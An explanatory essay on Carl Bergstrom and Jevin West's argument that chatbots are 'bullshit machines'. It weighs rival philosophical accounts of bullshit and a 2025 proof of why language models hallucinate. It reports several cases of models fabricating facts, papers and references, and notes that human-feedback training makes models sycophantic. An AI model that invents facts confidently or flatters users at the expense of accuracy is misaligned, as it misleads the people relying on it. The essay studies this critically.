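# Carl Bergstrom's critique of large language models as bullshit machines

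## Who Bergstrom and West are and what they mean by bullshit

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, and Jevin West, an information scientist, are professors at the University of Washington in Seattle. They argue that chatbots such as ChatGPT are bullshit machines. They adapt the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech whose speaker does not care whether it is true. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Bergstrom and West hold that such a system produces convincing prose without regard for its truth. Bergstrom and West (2025) make the case at length in a free online course, *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, where they also grant that AI systems will do a good deal of good and that language models are here to stay.

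### Two courses, a book and a game

Bergstrom trained in evolutionary biology and mathematical population genetics. According to the biography for his talk *Modern day oracles or bullshit machines*, his work includes the Eigenfactor metrics, which measure the influence of scholarly journals, and models of how misinformation spreads through social media and, more recently, through generative AI. Many people outside his field know him from his public communication during the COVID-19 pandemic. West uses computational methods to study the sociology of science and the spread of misinformation, as Stewart (2025) notes in *Modern Day Oracles or Bull\*\*\*\* Machines?*. He helped found the university's Center for an Informed Public and was its first director. The two have worked together for about twenty years and studied misinformation before they turned to language models.

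Their first joint course began as a joke. West mentioned that he planned to teach a class on big data, and Bergstrom answered that he would then have to teach one calling bullshit on big data. Joseph (2023), in *How's Your BS Detector?*, tells what followed. The university had no way to approve a course across two colleges, so the pair posted their syllabus online, where an influential blogger's mention made it famous before they had given a single lecture. When the university did allow a pilot, in spring 2017, students filled its 180 seats in one minute. Bergstrom and West turned the material into a book, *Calling Bullshit: The Art of Skepticism in a Data-Driven World*, in 2020. By their own count, in *Who is behind Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, instructors at over 130 universities now teach the course, and the book has sold over 100,000 copies in English and has appeared in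 eleven other languages. (Joseph gives more than twenty languages; the authors' own figure is the more cautious one.)

The course and the book deal mainly with numbers. In the course's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Bergstrom and West explain that they started work on it in 2015 out of frustration with how credulously scientific journals and the press reported research results. They were also criticizing the use of algorithms well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the third chapter of *Calling Bullshit*, Bergstrom and West (2020) borrow from the sociologist of science Bruno Latour the idea of a black box, a technique or device that readers can hardly inspect and so tend to take on trust. A statistical test or a machine-learning program can shield a weak claim from scrutiny in this way. They advise readers to leave the box shut and question what goes into it and what comes out, because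 in their experience the trouble is seldom in the technical details.

They try the method on a 2016 paper in which the engineers Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang claimed that a program could tell criminals from noncriminals by their headshots with nearly 90 percent accuracy. The input included about 1,100 pictures of noncriminals from websites such as professional networks and company staff pages, where people choose flattering portraits. It also included just over 700 official ID photos of convicted men, supplied by police departments. In its output, the program linked criminality to a narrower angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth and to a more curved upper lip, both of which change when a person smiles. Without looking at the algorithm, Bergstrom and West conclude that Wu and Zhang had built a smile detector.

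In 2019 Bergstrom and West launched a website, Which Face Is Real, that shows visitors a photograph of a real person beside a portrait generated by NVIDIA's StyleGAN program and asks them to pick the real one. They wanted people to know how easily anyone could now fake an identity, and they stress in the site's *Methodology* that they did not build the image generator. Visitors played about 4 million rounds in roughly two weeks and chose correctly about 70 percent of the time, according to the University of Washington Information School's *‘Calling BS’ duo opens new website asking ‘Which face is real?’* (2019). That rate applies only to the fakes of 2019. On the home page of *Which Face Is Real?* West and Bergstrom warned that people might fall behind the forgers within a few years, and their later guide for instructors, *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, notes that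 AI faces have improved a lot since.

The online course on language models followed in February 2025 as a series of five- to ten-minute lessons. Bergstrom and West expected parts of it to go out of date within a year or two, so they keep a public *Changelog* (2025) of every substantive revision, often with the old wording next to the new. It had seventeen dated entries by mid-September 2026. Most add an example or an explanation, but a few retract a claim. In the first, from February 2025, they withdrew the flat statement that language models do not engage in logical reasoning, after readers objected that some newer models arguably do. The same lesson still ends with a warning against thinking that the models are capable of logical reasoning. In September 2025, Bergstrom and West conceded that language models can pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by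 conversation, at least when the chat lasts five minutes and the judge is not an expert.

### What counts as bullshit

In *On Bullshit*, which first appeared in 1986, Frankfurt (1988) discusses lying as depending on a state of mind, the intention to deceive. The liar and the bullshitter both pretend to be trying to communicate the truth. The liar hides that he wants his listeners to believe something he takes to be false, so he must have a view about what is true. The bullshitter hides that he hardly cares whether his statements are true. In Frankfurt's words, "his intention is neither to report the truth nor to conceal it". A bullshitter can therefore say something true, by luck or because it suits him, and on Frankfurt's account it is still bullshit.

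Bergstrom and West follow Frankfurt loosely. In one example from their book, a friend who is late because he was watching videos blames the traffic, which is a lie. He then goes on about a stalled bus, the bridge where it stopped and the idiot who ran into it. Bergstrom and West class these details as bullshit because they dress up the first claim and make it tiresome to dispute. By Frankfurt's test, the details look like more lies, since the friend knows that there was no bus.

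The book's definition reflects this interest in technique. It covers words, statistics, graphics and other presentations that aim to persuade or impress people by distracting, overwhelming or intimidating them, with a "blatant disregard for truth, logical coherence ...". The home page of the course *Calling Bullshit* has a shorter ending, "blatant disregard for truth and logical coherence", but it had the longer one when Salon (2017) quoted it. In *The Nature of Bullshit*, the second lesson of the 2025 course, Bergstrom and West define bullshit as communication "intended to appear authoritative or persuasive" and made "without regard to its actual truth or logical consistency".

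They present this as the definition from their earlier course and don't explain the new wording, but the changes matter when the speaker is a machine. The definition no longer mentions distracting, overwhelming or intimidating an audience. "Blatant disregard", which suggests a speaker who ought to know better, has become "without regard", which could describe even a simple device. In the book they also named the bullshitter's attempt to conceal his indifference with rhetoric as a key element, and the later definition doesn't mention concealment. Each of these changes makes it easier to apply the word to a program. The definition still includes "intended", though, which requires someone to have an intention. The likeliest candidates are the companies that build chatbots, since Bergstrom and West write in the same lesson that LLMs "are designed to generate plausible answers" in an authoritative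 tone. They use the definition there to reject "hallucination", the usual technical name for a model's false or invented statements.

In *Deeper into Bullshit*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen locates the fault in the text, whatever the author's attitude. He starts from two senses of the noun in the Oxford English Dictionary: nonsense or rubbish, and trivial or insincere talk. Frankfurt had analysed something close to the second, where a statement is bullshit because of the attitude of the person who made it. Cohen cared about the first, which he knew from academic writing. In this sense, an honest person who reads some bullshit, believes it and repeats it in good faith has still uttered bullshit. A true statement could not be bullshit, even if the speaker was completely indifferent to the truth.

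Cohen was most interested in a defect he called "unclarifiable unclarity". A passage has it when it is obscure and cannot be made clear, because any clear version would no longer be recognisable as a version of what the author wrote. His test is to add or remove a "not". If the passage remains exactly as plausible, its reader has not grasped any claim in it. Cohen offers this as only one sufficient sign of unclarity, but Bergstrom and West, summarising him in their book, turn it into a test for bullshit in general. Cohen allowed that a text can also be bullshit because of other defects, such as arguments grossly deficient in logic or in attention to evidence, and irretrievable speculation.

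Frankfurt answered Cohen in a postscript to his book. According to Prospect, he objected that Cohen declines to define "clear" and so leaves his own notion of bullshit obscure. The objection has some force, because a difficult text may seem impossible to clarify until a good interpreter explains it. But Cohen came to think that he and Frankfurt were describing different things that share a name. He did not claim to have refuted Frankfurt about insincere talk, though he thought Frankfurt was wrong to suppose that this was the only interesting kind of bullshit.

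The charge against chatbots depends on which account is used. If bullshit depends on the speaker's attitude to truth, one must ask whether a program can have such an attitude, or whether having none is enough. A chatbot's correct answers are then as much bullshit as its wrong ones. If bullshit is a property of text, there is no need to ask whether the program has a mind. But chatbot prose is seldom unclear in Cohen's way, so only baseless claims and bad arguments would count as bullshit, and correct answers would not. Bergstrom and West list Cohen's essay in the first week of their *Calling Bullshit* syllabus, but for the lesson on language models they refer teachers to Frankfurt.

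### How a language model produces text

In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, the first lesson of the 2025 course, Bergstrom and West ask the reader to finish a sentence about a horse and a cow that have eaten their fill of grass and return home to the... Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. Filling in blanks like this one is the basic operation of every model this report discusses.

A language model learns to predict the next word from ordinary text, which its developers cut into pairs of a context and the word that follows. In an example from *Hamlet* on a University of Toronto teaching page, "not" follows "To be or", and "to" follows "To be or not". During training, the program guesses the next word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program to make the right word more likely. In use, the program predicts a word, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer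 text until it has written a paragraph or a page. The unit is really a token, which is often a fragment of a word. Bergstrom and West attribute the method's recent success to three things: the transformer, a network design that researchers published in 2017; the huge quantity of text on the internet; and enough computing power to train on it. They conclude from this procedure that the models lack even a fundamental sense of truth and falsehood, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

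A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with another question, because that can be a likely continuation. Developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training rewards the kinds they prefer. This teaches the model what a reply should look like. But because people like agreement and praise, it also tends to make the model sycophantic, so that it flatters users and agrees with them at the expense of accuracy. Bergstrom and West added their explanation of this stage to the lesson only in April 2026, fourteen months after the launch.

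Many newer systems write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. Each new word depends on all the text so far, so these steps affect the answer, and a model that first writes out the stages of a sum has more text to base the result on than one that must state it at once. Chatbots often show users this text, or a summary of it, as the model's reasoning. Bergstrom and West deny that it accurately describes what the model is doing, and in a *Changelog* entry of July 2025 they class such summaries as bullshit too. Newer systems also use retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation. The system runs a web search and adds passages from the results to the text that the model is continuing. The model then writes its answer, often with links. It can thus use documents that were not in its training data, but it still composes the answer by prediction and can misreport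 what it found.

In 2020 Bergstrom and West told readers that they didn't need to understand how an algorithm works to judge its results. In the first two lessons of their 2025 course, they explain how large language models work and argue from that about how much the output is worth. This argument is more ambitious than the one about the smiling headshots, but also more open to challenge, because developers keep changing how the models work.

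## The argument that chatbots bullshit rather than hallucinate

Bergstrom publicly called Meta's language model Galactica a bullshit generator two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Meta had trained Galactica on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents, and put a demonstration online on 15 November 2022. It advertised the model as a tool that could summarize papers, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users got invented papers attributed to real scientists, an article on the history of bears in space, and an answer denying that one plus two equals three. Meta took the demonstration down after two days.

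That same week Bergstrom wrote on Twitter that Galactica "pretends to be a portal to knowledge" but was "just a random bullshit generator", in a post that The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica* reproduces. He told the technology site CNET that Meta had presented the program as a place to get facts, but that it behaved like a game in which autocomplete finishes a half-written sentence. CNET's reporter added, in a passage that World Culture Pictorial's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* reprints, that Galactica had no motive and did not actively try to produce bullshit. The difficulty about intention was therefore present from the start. Meta had also already used the rival word, warning on the Galactica website that the model might "hallucinate", according to Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense*.

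Other people were using the word "bullshit" too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, complained that week that Galactica mixed reality with bullshit too finely for anyone to separate them. On 29 November Snoswell and Burgess, writing for Australia's ADM+S Centre, described Galactica as an "authoritative, but subtly wrong bullshit generator". In December the business scholar Ethan Mollick called ChatGPT a "consummate bullshitter" because it would readily explain how we know that dinosaurs had a civilization. Jeremy Wyatt's talk on the philosophical debate, *Output first*, names seven works from 2022 and 2023 that made the comparison, including one that Bergstrom co-wrote. Bergstrom did not invent the charge, but unlike most of the others, he said whose bullshit it was.

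On 13 February 2023, Bergstrom wrote in a post addressed to Meta, OpenAI and Google that their chatbots were bullshitting rather than hallucinating, "because that's what you designed it to do". He quoted the definition of bullshit from the *Calling Bullshit* course. In an earlier, undated exchange on Mastodon, the writer James Gleick had asked him whether OpenAI had chosen to make ChatGPT plausible without being accurate, or whether any large language model would turn out that way. Bergstrom answered that he believed the problem was inherent in the approach. The two statements are compatible, since a company can choose to release a product whose faults it cannot remove. But the argument Bergstrom later published depends on a fault in the decision to sell the technology, which is distinct from a fault in the technique.

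### The essay of April 2023

Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, an evolutionary biologist at Yale, made the case at length in an Undark opinion piece, *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*. Their argument has five steps.

1. To hallucinate is to have a false perception, which can lead to false beliefs. A language model has no sense impressions, and no beliefs in the conventional sense, so "hallucination" misdescribes what it does.
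2. "Confabulation", the psychiatric term for unknowingly producing a false memory to fill a gap, comes closer. But in medicine both words refer to an apparent malfunction of the senses or the mind.
3. A chatbot's false answer is not a malfunction. When ChatGPT claims that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, it is doing what its developers designed it to do, which is to make up plausible replies and to guess when the training data run out.
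4. Language models fit the definition of bullshit as persuasive language without regard to truth or logic, because they do not know whether their output is true and the rules of logic do not constrain it.
5. Bullshit requires an intention, but the intention need not be the program's. Developers supply it when they design a program to impress or persuade people "without taking care to maximize the truth or logical consistency" of its output.

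Bergstrom and Ogbunu conclude that chatbots bullshit. They acknowledge that bullshitting seems to imply an agency and depth of thought that AI systems lack, and they reply to this objection in the fifth step of their argument. They think the choice of word matters because the words people use for an error shape how they respond to it, and a chatbot might one day make up a fact about which drugs suit a patient.

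### Perception and malfunction

"Hallucination" has a technical meaning that does not mention perception, though few people defend the word as a literal description. Researchers at OpenAI, whom Wyatt quotes, used it in 2025 for cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn’t true". Engineers also speak of computer memory and computer viruses, and nobody thinks these terms mean that computers remember or fall ill as people do. Bergstrom and Ogbunu know that the word has a history in computing, which they trace to the 1980s, but they object to its effect on the public. They think it encourages people to believe that AI works much as brains do. They may be right, but they give no evidence that readers react this way.

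Bergstrom and Ogbunu's own word, "bullshit", is open to the same complaint as "hallucination". In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) group hallucination, confabulation and bullshitting together as "mental metaphors", because all three describe a chatbot's mistakes with words for human perception, thought or action. They cite the Undark essay as an example of the bullshit metaphor. They argue that a chatbot that produces a false answer is doing none of these things, and that the metaphors don't help anyone understand chatbots' factual mistakes. This is a serious objection if the chatbot is supposed to be the bullshitter, because Bergstrom and Ogbunu would then have replaced "hallucination" with another word borrowed from human behavior.

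They reject "confabulation" only because it implies a malfunction, but they could have criticized it more strongly. By their own definition, a person who confabulates does so unknowingly and takes the false memory for a real one. The word therefore implies belief, and they had just denied that language models have beliefs in the usual sense.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu are right that a false answer is not a malfunction if working as designed means that the program's mechanism is running normally. The program goes through the same steps when it gives 2.5 billion as the population of Mars as when it gives the right population for France. Their claim is weaker if working as designed means doing what the makers wanted, because OpenAI did not want its program to invent a population for Mars. In a 2023 blog post quoted by the news service Nordot, the company described improving factual accuracy as "a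 significant focus". In 2025, OpenAI researchers traced the errors to training and testing procedures that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. That supports Bergstrom and Ogbunu's statement that the models guess by design, but it also implies that the guessing is a side effect of choices that developers could change.

The argument shows that true and false answers come from the same process. In *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (2025), Ethan Landes likewise argues that calling an inaccurate answer a hallucination treats it as a defect in something that usually works, when the system was operating as intended. Anyone who accepts this should be wary of any word that applies only to the wrong answers. Bergstrom and West are not always so careful. In their 2025 lesson they write that language models are bullshitting when they "get things wrong", which leaves unclear what the models are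 doing when they get things right.

### Indifference without a mind

According to Wyatt, *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, set off the academic debate. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his aims, and soft bullshit if he does not. Frankfurt's bullshitter, who hides his indifference, produces the hard kind. They argue that language models produce at least soft bullshit, but leave open whether the models also produce hard bullshit, since that depends on whether a program can have intentions.

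The distinction removes the need for an intention to deceive, but indifference still sounds like a state of mind. According to Sarah Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, Hicks, Humphries and Slater understand it in a purely negative way, so that a speaker is indifferent to anything he has no attitude about. A program with no attitudes is therefore automatically indifferent. Their popular article in Scientific American, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, argues that ChatGPT and similar programs are, in a technical sense, bullshit machines because they cannot care whether what they say is true.

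The argument that chatbots bullshit because they cannot care about truth would also apply to pocket calculators and printed encyclopedias, yet nobody calls those bullshit machines. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that a calculator is not a speaker, but then they would have to show that a chatbot is one, and Fisher doubts that they can. On the standard philosophical view, saying something requires the right kind of intention, so stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" have not said anything. If language models have no intentions, they say nothing either, and so cannot be indifferent to the truth of what they say.

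People who doubt that chatbots are agents disagree about whether to call their output bullshit. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a response on Springer Nature Communities, argues that the paper misapplies Frankfurt's concept to a system that is not an agent. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz takes the lack of agency as a reason to use the word. He argues that chatbots often produce text in the form of an apology, but that these apologies are bullshit because chatbots are not the kind of linguistic or moral agents that can apologize. A contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, judged such an apology differently in 2023. ChatGPT had told him about a scientific study that did not exist, and admitted the fabrication when he pressed it. He decided that the admission turned bullshit into a lie. D'Cruz's position is more consistent, because the contributor also held that ChatGPT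 merely strings together likely words, and on that view the apology was only more likely words.

Fisher agrees that the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right, and she tries to state it without mentioning minds. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as "issuing propositional content in response to fact-seeking prompts" without having assessed whether that content is true. The reference to fact-seeking prompts excludes fiction, since someone who asks for a story does not expect reliable information. Fisher asks whether anything in the system checks the content against information that would confirm or refute it, rather than whether the system has an attitude to truth. She argues that chatbots differ from the wind because their developers built them to give convincing replies, and because their output plays the same part in a conversation as a person's answer would.

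By this definition, a model that only predicts the next word is always bullshitting when someone asks it for a fact. Fisher thinks developers can stop this. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an event she knew no record of. It produced a story about a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992, with laughing onlookers and photographers. When she repeated the request in November, it replied that there was no documented incident of this kind. This suggested to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, though she adds in a note that it probably had not, because other people could still get false accounts from the same or similar prompts.

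The example is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT has changed, but it shows what a change would look like. A system could compare its draft with published material before showing it to the user, and delete or flag whatever does not match. It could also recognize a factual question and send it elsewhere. Fisher holds that ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting when it passes a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram|Alpha, which computes the answer from their coordinates. She says the same of a system that retrieves a statement from an outside source and passes it on.

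Fisher's standard is easy to meet. A chatbot's answer can be false and its sources poor, because people who rely on poor evidence are mistaken rather than bullshitting. A chatbot that consulted one unreliable website would pass. It is also not always clear when a system has assessed whether a statement is true. Fisher exempts statements that a system retrieves rather than generates freely, but a chatbot with web search usually does both. She also assumes that ordinary prediction involves no assessment of truth, "as far as we know". That assumption is wrong if training gives a model some internal record of which statements are true and the model uses it.

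### Judging the answer and not the speaker

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) agree with Hicks, Humphries and Slater that language models produce bullshit at least some of the time, but they propose locating it in the output, as Cohen did, rather than in the speaker. Wyatt reports three reasons for this view.

It is misleading to call language models wholly indifferent to the truth, because those that developers have tuned for correctness appear to track it to some degree. Yet these models still produce answers that are false, exaggerated, illogical, shallow or falsely profound, and an account that judges the output can still classify those answers as bullshit. The comparison with a human bullshitter also treats the program too much like a person. Someone who does not care whether his remarks are true is at least capable of caring, but whether a language model is capable of caring is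 highly contentious. Finally, Gunkel and Coghlan want an account that does not condemn every output. Wyatt illustrates this with two requests. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on theories of truth, and it lists five that do not exist. He gives Claude a draft and asks for a harsh referee's report, and the report points out real flaws in his argument. It is natural to call the list bullshit, but hardly anyone would call the report bullshit.

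Wyatt turns to the philosopher Florian Cova for a fuller definition. In 2024 Cova described bullshit as something that seems valuable at first but turns out on inspection to be "hot air". In his example, a waiter in a pompous French restaurant tells a tourist that a dish is the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence. The tourist orders it and gets sardines in oil. The name is chosen with some respect for truth, since a diner used to such menus could work out roughly what it means, but it is still bullshit. Cova defines an assertion as bullshit if it appears to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked more closely would find the contribution much less interesting. For Cova, looking closely includes seeking easily available evidence that the assertion is true.

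On Wyatt's own, shorter definition, an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of that inquiry's aims. He lists features that make this more likely, including vagueness, triviality, irrelevance, inaccuracy and complete fabrication.

Wyatt also needs a new definition of bullshitting that can apply to programs, because Cova's requires the bullshitter to be aware that his reasons are poor. For Wyatt, something is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Whether a model is bullshitting therefore depends on the setting. A model that has learned only from medical articles and always answers directly is likely to produce bullshit if someone asks when Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. A model that has a large store of information about early American history and is trained to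 answer only when it has the answer is unlikely to do so. By this test, a chatbot that gives useful answers most of the time would not be bullshitting at all, even if it sometimes listed many invented articles.

These accounts avoid the objection about intention, but Wyatt's definition also counts some honest errors as bullshit. If a careful historian gives the wrong year for a battle and the answer does nothing for the person who asked, Wyatt must call it bullshit. Bergstrom and Ogbunu wanted a word that would indicate where a chatbot's errors come from. Wyatt treats that as a separate question about gaps in the training data or the design of the model, which his use of "bullshit" does not answer. He also admits that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons are not decisive, since someone might develop a better account of the process than the one in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit*.

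### Two answers about Mars

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many people live on Mars, and it answers without looking anything up. One time it answers "Nobody lives on Mars", and another time "2.5 billion people live on Mars". The same mechanism produces both answers. The table shows the judgment that follows from each position.

| Position | "Nobody lives on Mars" | "2.5 billion people live on Mars" | Ground |
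|---|---|---|---|
| Bergstrom and Ogbunu, by their definition | Bullshit | Bullshit | The developers aimed at persuasive text without enough care for truth |
| Hicks, Humphries and Slater | Soft bullshit | Soft bullshit | The program has no concern for truth |
| Fisher | Mindless bullshitting | Mindless bullshitting | Nothing in the system assessed the content |
| Pantsar and Fabry | Outside their argument | A mistake, but not bullshit | The word is a mental metaphor that explains nothing |
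| Gunkel and Coghlan | Not bullshit | Bullshit | Only the second answer is defective |
| Cova | Not bullshit | Bullshit | Only the second answer collapses on inspection |
| Wyatt | Not bullshit | Bullshit | Only the second answer fails the person who asked |

If the chatbot consults a website first, Fisher no longer counts either answer as bullshitting, even if the website is a hoax and the chatbot repeats its figure of 2.5 billion. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have no reason to change their verdict, because a program that searches the web still cannot care about the truth. Gunkel and Coghlan, Cova, and Wyatt have no reason to change theirs either, because they look only at the words. Cova could call even the true answer bullshit if the chatbot gave it in the waiter's manner, as "Mars at present sustains a resident human population of precisely zero," and it seemed to offer more than the plain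 fact.

It is harder to accept that the plain statement "Nobody lives on Mars" is bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, that people are right more often than chance, so true sentences are somewhat more likely than false ones, and a program that predicts likely text will often produce them. But it does not follow that the program intends to convey truths, and good human bullshit often has some truth in it too. They also write, as Nordot reports, that "the inaccuracies show that it is bullshitting, even when it’s right". That is a bad inference as it stands, because conscientious people also make mistakes, and their mistakes do not show that they were bullshitting when they were right, so the case has to rest on how the model works.

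Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, goes further. In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) republished, she said that language models only ever make things up, and that when their text turns out to be correct, "that is by chance". A correct answer may be accidental in the sense that nobody checked it, but it is not random. As Fisher points out, a model writes that the capital of France is Paris because that sequence of words appears far more often in its training data than the same sentence with Berlin.

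Landes accepts that a chatbot's true and false answers are both bullshit, and asks whether people can learn from them. If a friend lies by always claiming to have slept less than he did, and says he slept three hours, we can infer that he slept longer. If he is bullshitting, and picks a low number with no idea how long he slept, we can infer nothing. But Landes argues that we can still learn from bullshit about things we can check. He imagines himself bored in front of Monet's paintings of haystacks, remarking for effect that the village in the background depicts both stasis and change. His companion looks and sees that this is true. Landes recommends using chatbots in this way, for code that people can run or moral arguments they can think through.

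His advice is sensible, but the comparison with the sleepy friend overstates the case. A friend who picks a number at random gives no evidence about his sleep, but a chatbot that is right about capital cities nearly every time does give evidence about them, whether or not it cares about the truth. "Bullshit", in the sense that covers the true answer about Mars, describes how a statement came about, not how likely it is to be true.

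### Whose intention

Bergstrom and Ogbunu attribute the intention to the developers, so much of the argument now depends on what the developers intend. This has real advantages. It answers Pantsar and Fabry's complaint about mental metaphors, because engineers and executives do have minds. It also explains why a calculator is not a bullshit machine. A calculator is as unable to care about truth as a chatbot is, but its makers set out to get the sums right. Some readers of Hicks, Humphries and Slater also look to the developers. Hackaday's summary of their paper moves the chatbot from soft to hard bullshit once the aims of the people who built and trained it are considered.

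But if the intention belongs to a company, then the company is bullshitting, and the chatbot is its tool. This requires the company to want the chatbot's text to impress or persuade, and to disregard whether the text is true.

There is little reason to doubt that the developers of a commercial chatbot want it to persuade, although wanting a reply to be fluent and helpful is not quite the same thing. Whether they disregard truth is less clear, because Bergstrom and Ogbunu's wording is inconsistent. They define bullshit as language produced "without regard" to truth, but ask only whether developers failed to "maximize" truth. Hardly anyone maximizes truth, and a newspaper with one fact-checker is not bullshitting just because it could hire a second. Bergstrom makes a similar slip in a later Mastodon post, where he writes that language models are "literally designed" to generate plausible-sounding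 bullshit. Developers design them to generate plausible text, and whether that amounts to bullshit depends on how much care they take over its truth.

Galactica is a good example in support of the charge. Meta offered it to scientists as a source of knowledge, and a spokesperson later told CNET that it was a research experiment and "not a source of truth". The warnings on the website weaken the charge somewhat, since Frankfurt's bullshitter hides his indifference to the truth and Meta had disclosed that the output might be false and still sound confident. But the site also invited people to use Galactica in ways that the warnings made unwise. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes an exchange in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the quick trials that people were posting. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that in that case the demo should not invite people to submit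 titles for encyclopedia articles.

The charge does not apply in the same way to a company that trains its chatbot for correctness, connects it to a search engine and has it show its sources. Bergstrom and Ogbunu noted that an early version of this, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, already came with disclaimers and references, but held that the underlying model was still making things up. That objection concerns how the model works, whereas they had attributed the intention to the people who design the product. Those designers' efforts to make it accurate are evidence about what they intend, even when the efforts fall short.

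The objection about intention does not defeat the claim that a company bullshits by means of a chatbot when it builds the program to sound authoritative, offers it as a source of facts, and does not take reasonable care that the answers are true. This claim covers true answers as well as false ones, and it can hold for one product and not another. Fisher's claim also survives the objection because she never mentions intention, although she leaves open whether "bullshitting" is then literal or a metaphor. The objection does defeat the claim that the program itself is a bullshitter merely because it cannot care, unless one accepts that a calculator is a bullshitter for the same reason.

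If a chatbot bullshits because a machine cannot care, no improvement will stop it, but if the cause is that its makers take too little care, they can fix the problem, and observers have to reassess the product each time it changes. Bergstrom still used the general label in the title of a talk in Copenhagen in 2026. To justify it, he needs evidence about what developers do now, which Galactica cannot provide.

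## Whether a system trained to predict text can track the truth

In the first two lessons of their 2025 course, Bergstrom and West come close to claiming that a program that predicts text can never do better than guess. If that is true, a company's efforts at accuracy count for little. The first lesson says that language models don't have "a fundamental sense of truth and falsehood" and generate plausible dialogue that resembles their training text. The second says that the models have "no ground truth" (engineers' term for the verified answers against which they check a system) and that the models' words do not refer to things in the world. On their account, a model that makes something up is doing what its makers designed it to do: "guess, and sound confident while doing it".

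They have kept to this view. In February 2025 they withdrew the neighbouring sentence about logical reasoning but left the one about truth and falsehood in place. Ten days later, according to the *Changelog*, they added, in a passage on AI-written news, that a language model "has no underlying factual model".

These sentences run together three claims that evidence can test separately:

- Training does not reward a model for being right.
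- Nothing inside a model separates true statements from false ones.
- Developers therefore cannot remove the falsehoods.

The "therefore" needs an argument, because a program might pick up many facts while learning to imitate an encyclopedia, even if nobody rewarded it for getting facts right.

### What training rewards

During pretraining, the program learns to predict the next word, whether or not the text is true. If thousands of websites repeat a myth, the program's predictions are more accurate when it predicts the myth.

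Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fitted closely to its training text would produce falsehoods even if that text contained none. Their proof compares the task of generating statements with the task of sorting them into valid ones and errors.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject. Build a sorting test in which half the items come from the training text, and so are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count the model as voting "valid" when that probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and as voting "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

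*rate of errors in generation ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ*

The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof covers two ways a model can fail the sorting test. First, it may put an error above the threshold, which means it generates that error with a probability of more than 1 divided by the number of errors. The same error appears in the test with a probability of only 1 divided by twice the number of errors, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's generation error rate as to its sorting error rate. Second, the model may put valid statements below the threshold. A calibrated model has to place about as much probability below the threshold as the training text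 does. The valid statements there can account for only a little of that probability, because each has such a small share, so the rest goes to errors.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model sorts every date as an error. It is wrong on the valid half of the test, which gives a sorting error rate of 0.5, and δ is zero. By the formula, the model must name a wrong date at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7 percent. It does so 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 percent.

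The proof yields a rule of thumb for facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern. Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Applying this to training text, Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20 percent of the birthdays in it appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how many others the text never mentions. They are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

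The rule also needs a very large sample. One of the terms the full theorem subtracts is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples that term is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate on birthdays from 20 percent to about 8. With a hundred million it is about 1.5 points.

The theorem also doesn't explain why chatbots have invented so many references. Authors, journals and universities list the same articles repeatedly, so references should seldom be one-off facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This is close to what Bergstrom and West mean when they say that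 a language model has no underlying factual model.

A mathematical result by Kalai and colleagues counts against another of Bergstrom and West's arguments, that the models lack a sense of truth because they are autocomplete systems. Kalai and colleagues point out that their result holds for any model fitted to a body of text, however it produces its words, and that people also speak one word at a time. They argue that errors arise when the training text doesn't settle a question and the model has to resemble the text anyway.

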